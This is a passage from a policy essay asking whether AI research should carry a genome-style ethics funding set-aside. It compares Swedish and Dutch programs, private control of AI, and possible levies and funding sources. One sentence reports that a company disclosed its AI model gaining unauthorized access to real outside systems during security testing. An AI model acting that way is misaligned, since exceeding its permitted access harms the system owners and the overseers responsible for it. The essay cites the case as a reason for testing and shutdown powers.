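| WASP, total funding | SEK 4 billion | SEK 7.2 billion |
| WASP-HS, total funding | up to SEK 660 million | SEK 765 million |
| WASP-HS as a share of WASP | 16.5% | 10.6% |
| The same share, using average funding per year | about 20% | about 16% |

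The last row adjusts for the different periods the two programs cover. By either measure, WASP-HS's funding has fallen relative to WASP's. If it had kept its original ratio to WASP's total, WASP-HS would have about SEK 1.2 billion. WASP, the technical program, will run until at least 2034, three years after the current funding for WASP-HS ends.

These figures probably overstate how much Sweden spends on studying AI's consequences, because WASP-HS also supports other work. Umeå University's *Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program* lists a project on artificial agents in online political debate, which would fit easily into an ELSI program. It also lists one that uses machine learning to develop better statistical methods for finding causes in large datasets, which applies AI rather than studying its effects.

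Two foundations that mainly support the humanities and social sciences originally funded WASP-HS, with money from outside WASP's budget. They set it up to be independent of WASP, although the two programs collaborate on doctoral training. Umeå University, which coordinates WASP-HS, now lists the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation as a third donor, so some of the money comes from the same source as WASP's. One advantage of the separation is that WASP-HS has its own chair and director, whereas ELSI grants depended on the head of the genome project. The programs are still close, since all the foundations belong to one family's group and WASP had recruited Virginia Dignum, the first research director of WASP-HS, to Sweden.

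The program is still active and has started a joint project for 2026 and 2027 with the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study's *Human Futures* (2026) and institutes in Japan and South Africa. No law requires the foundations to continue funding the program after 2031.

### The Dutch ELSA Labs

The Netherlands once reserved a percentage of its genomics budget for research on social effects. For AI, it has instead held separate grant competitions, each with its own budget. The grants pay for ELSA (ethical, legal and societal aspects) Labs, where researchers work with public bodies and companies on particular uses of AI.

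NWO, the Dutch research council, and the Netherlands AI Coalition ran the first competition jointly. NWO's *More than 10 million euros for Human-centred AI-research in ELSA Labs* (2022) announced five winning projects, on subjects including defense and justice, which together received more than €10.9 million. The Netherlands AI Coalition says the projects last five to six years, so they should run until at least 2027.

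Those five labs worked on questions from public bodies. AiNed, an AI project of the government's National Growth Fund, funded a later competition with a budget of about €8 million. This was closer to the genome arrangement, because a fund meant to develop the country's AI was also paying for research on its effects. But Holland High Tech explains that, because the Growth Fund was paying, at least half of the new labs would study questions from companies developing AI products for the market.

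Like embedded ELSI, the labs can tell a company or a ministry how to build a system more fairly, but they are poorly placed to conclude that nobody should build it. The rules of the first competition already required the research to support new technology that respects public values and rights. When companies also supply the research questions, they can leave out any they don't want answered.

The labs' funders want lessons that apply beyond single cases. ILLC's *NGF AiNed ELSA Labs*, the notice of an AiNed competition that closed in October 2024, includes the question of what can be learned from specific cases about human-centered AI in general. The labs' funding is less secure than a set-aside would be, because each competition needs new money and a larger Dutch budget for AI would not automatically pay for more labs.

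## Does the comparison between genome research and AI hold?

James Watson could promise 3 percent of NIH's genome budget to ethics research because he controlled that budget. No official has similar control over AI funding, because private companies pay for most of the work. The federal government funds AI research that "intentionally complements industry investments," according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Brigitte Nerlich, in Making Science Public, lists private control as an obstacle to copying ELSI, along with the speed of development and the mathematics involved, but private control weakens the comparison most.

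### The private genome company

The public genome project also had a private competitor, Celera, which the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer founded in 1998 to sequence the human genome first. The ELSI set-aside was a share of agency budgets, so it did not apply to Celera. The company sold access to its data and filed preliminary patent applications on thousands of genes. It also chose its own donors, and in 2002 Venter revealed that much of the DNA it had sequenced was his own. The public project had recruited extra donors so that its sequence would not come mostly from one person.

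In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams measured an effect of Celera's control over its data by comparing genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that the public project had already released. Celera's genes led to roughly 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development. Celera's control over each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, usually within a couple of years.

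Competition from the publicly funded Human Genome Project limited Celera's power, which no ethics grant could have done. AI companies have no public rival on that scale. OpenAI alone spends more than four times as much on research and development as the federal government spends on AI research.

### No single budget

In 1993 Congress could make one director responsible for funding ELSI. Nineteen federal agencies and offices reported core AI research for fiscal 2025. For a similar AI program, Congress would have to require each of them to fund it or let one body collect from the rest. It would also have to define AI research. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, counts chips designed for neural networks as AI but puts general work on brain-inspired computing in another category. An agency that wanted to protect its laboratories could relabel projects to reduce what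 it owed.

The genome project also had an end date, which AI research lacks. This difference matters less, since NHGRI has continued its ELSI program for more than 20 years after the project finished.

### Speed and secrecy

Genetic tests reached patients gradually, which gave scholars some warning. But OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone at once in November 2022, and Nelson recalls that schools reacted by banning it (Nelson and Green). NHGRI's larger ELSI grants can run for five years, so a chatbot study of that length that began in the month of ChatGPT's release would still be unfinished.

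The speed of AI weakens the case for ethics research as advance warning, but it gives researchers real events to study. Critics accused ELSI scholars of speculating about technologies that barely existed, whereas *An ELSI for AI* (Nelson, 2025) opens with a man who went to the hospital after following ChatGPT's advice to add sodium bromide to his diet. Nelson concedes that nobody has comprehensive data on how often AI fails, and a grant program could pay for collecting it. Some of this research is fairly quick. Nelson, the journalist Julia Angwin and the technologist Rina Palta asked five popular chatbots about American elections and routinely got inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers.

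Access is a harder problem. The original ELSI program did not need a right of access, because social scientists could watch geneticists at work and the public project released its sequence for anyone to use. In *Field Theory*, Nelson (2026) writes that commercial AI companies do not disclose their training data, change models without warning, and can withdraw access or charge more than a university can pay. Nelson attributes much of this secrecy to commercial choice rather than to the technology itself. If that is right, a law or contract could open the models to researchers, but grant money alone would not, so an AI version of ELSI would also need a right of access.

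Nerlich's point about mathematics would still apply if companies made everything public. People can picture DNA as a code and gene editing as snipping, but they have no similar picture of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Nerlich suggests training people to translate between developers and the public. The difficulty is probably smaller when the public is only choosing goals, such as how to weigh fairness against accuracy, but people would still need an expert to check whether the developer had met those goals.

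### Information about people and systems that act

The main concern in the genome program was what an insurer, an employer or a relative might learn from someone's DNA. Some harms from AI are similar. Facial recognition software misidentified Trevis Williams, who reportedly spent more than two days in jail although location data put him miles from the crime. In WIRED's *Alondra Nelson Wants to Make Science and Tech More Just*, Nelson said that genetics and AI are both "data centric." The comparison helps with harms of this kind because ELSI scholars have studied privacy, consent and discrimination for decades.

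The comparison helps much less when the harm comes from something the system does. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine are suing OpenAI over his suicide, which they say ChatGPT contributed to by advising him on methods. Restricting who could see his data would not have protected him from such advice. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed cases in which its model gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security testing. Harms like these call for testing, limits on what a system can do and someone with the power to shut it down. The nearest case in genetics is the editing of embryos, which He Jiankui carried out despite years of ethical debate.

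### Five percent of what?

The amount that ELSI's 5 percent would raise for AI depends heavily on which spending it is applied to. The National Science and Technology Council estimates that federal agencies spent $2.36 billion on core AI research in fiscal 2025, plus $1.83 billion on AI within other computing programs. Congress might exempt the military share, which is about a fifth of the total. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to TechSpot. Zitron made the company's accounts public in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, after seeing audited documents that the Financial Times verified.

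The share for ethics research could also be calculated from a narrower part of federal AI spending. The National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $636 million on AI in fiscal 2024, and NITRD lists a request of $72.3 million for a group of national AI research institutes in fiscal 2025.

| Base | Source and year | Total | 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research and development | TechSpot, 2025 | $19.18 billion | $959 million |
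| The same, without payments to Microsoft | TechSpot, 2025 | $8.59 billion | $430 million |
| All federal AI research | National Science and Technology Council, fiscal 2025 estimate | $4.19 billion | $210 million |
| All federal AI research | National Science and Technology Council, fiscal 2026 request | $2.82 billion | $141 million |
| Core federal AI research only | National Science and Technology Council, fiscal 2025 estimate | $2.36 billion | $118 million |
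| NSF's AI funding | NSF, fiscal 2024 plan | $636 million | $32 million |
| National AI research institutes | NITRD, fiscal 2025 request | $72.3 million | $3.6 million |

The largest of these sums is about 40 times the cost of NHGRI's 2023 ELSI program, and the smallest is less than a sixth of it.

More than half of OpenAI's research spending went to Microsoft, presumably in large part for computing. If a company persuaded the government that renting computers does not count as research, it could cut its bill by half or more. Outsiders would struggle to check the claim. Epoch AI, a research group that breaks down spending at three AI companies, could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

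Ethics funding set as a percentage of a research budget also rises and falls with that budget. OpenAI's research spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the president's request for federal AI research in 2026 was a third below the 2025 estimate. Congress did not have to accept that request, but a federal set-aside could easily shrink in the years when companies were expanding fastest.

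Even so, 5 percent would be a noticeable change at NSF. Its social science directorate accounted for $12.4 million, just under 2 percent, of the AI money in the 2024 plan, and some of that may have paid for using AI as a research tool. The president's 2027 request would eliminate the directorate and cut NSF's overall budget by 54 percent, according to *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*.

### Ways to reach private money

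Agencies can attach conditions to grants and to the use of government supercomputers. They could require a laboratory to spend a share of an award on ethics research or to open its model to outside scholars. An agency can do this only if it has legal authority and the recipient wants the help. Celera sequenced the genome with private money, and a company that pays Microsoft more than $10 billion a year for computing does not need a government supercomputer. The conditions would therefore apply mostly to universities and small firms.

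The government has leverage over larger companies through purchasing, which Nelson's working group is studying. A contract could require a supplier to admit researchers or pay for an independent study of its product. It could not simply send the supplier's money into an agency's grant program, because federal law generally requires agencies to hand money they receive to the Treasury. Congress would have to create a fund to receive the money.

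A levy would apply even to companies that want nothing from the government. Britain introduced one for gambling in April 2025, after years of relying on donations whose size the operators chose. Gambling companies now pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings, and a fifth of the money goes to research. For an American levy on AI, Congress would have to pass a law setting the rate, what the levy is charged on, and who spends the proceeds. Revenue would be simpler to charge it on than research spending. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a levy of 0.1 percent would have raised $16.3 million from one company in six months, compared with $23.5 million for NHGRI's whole set-aside in fiscal 2023.

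Any willing company can make a voluntary pledge, but a pledge meant to last needs a binding contract or money paid in advance to independent trustees. In 2019 Amazon and NSF each agreed to provide up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. NSF chose the projects without Amazon's involvement, but the sum was tiny by the industry's standards.

Some companies already have a legal duty to consider the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty allows its directors to fund ethics research but does not require them to spend any particular amount. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty, so a user harmed by the product could not.

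Nelson responds to the problem of private control by arguing that distrust slows adoption. She told Green that engaging the public is a matter of "your brand" and of standing in the market. The argument is plausible where consumers can choose another chatbot, but Anthropic's sales suggest it has limits. The company's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while, by Nelson's account, distrust of AI was high in the United States and Britain. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. An employer can buy AI that its workers distrust, and Nelson notes that people often have no choice about using it.

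### Does company money shape the research?

If companies paid for the research, their money might influence what scholars study. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies, and the same was true of those who worked on AI ethics. The study measured how common this funding was but did not establish that it changed anyone's conclusions.

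Two later studies compared what companies and universities publish. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Nur Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 6 million articles and 32 million patent citations. It found that most AI firms did little or no research on AI's ethical, social and legal aspects, and those that did covered a narrower range of topics than universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Ilan Strauss and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Nelson's "thick alignment" is meant to catch these problems.

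Both studies concern research by companies' own employees, who may have different skills and interests from academics. The evidence from medicine is stronger. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that company-sponsored ones reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than others. Juengst proposed a similar comparison of funded and unfunded ELSI scholars, which would also be the right test for AI ethics. Until someone does that, the safest arrangement is for companies to provide the money and an independent body to choose the grants.

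### Safety research, regulation or oversight instead

Some people would rather spend the money elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues, who asked for a third of AI research budgets, wanted much of it to go to technical safety. If a model can break into computer systems, engineers who can stop it are more useful than a historian of eugenics. Others would first fund regulators or independent inspectors, who, unlike an ELSI grantee, could delay a dangerous product. The genome program's record supports them, as its researchers had the most success when an agency with power was ready to listen.

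Supporters of ELSI reply that engineering, regulation and inspection all depend on the kind of research it funds. Engineers need to know which behavior to prevent, and for the companion chatbots that worry Nelson, somebody has to study teenagers to find out. Regulators need evidence of harm before they can write a rule that will survive a challenge in court. Inspectors need methods, and Nelson's test of chatbots on election questions is a small example of one.

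The reply is persuasive about the research but less so about the set-aside. A regulator could commission the studies it needed from its own budget and act on the results, so scholars would not have to find an agency willing to consider their findings. But it would probably ask narrower questions and have little reason to pay for criticism of its own rules. Grants for projects that scholars propose are better suited to supporting such criticism, provided neither the regulator nor the companies choose the projects.
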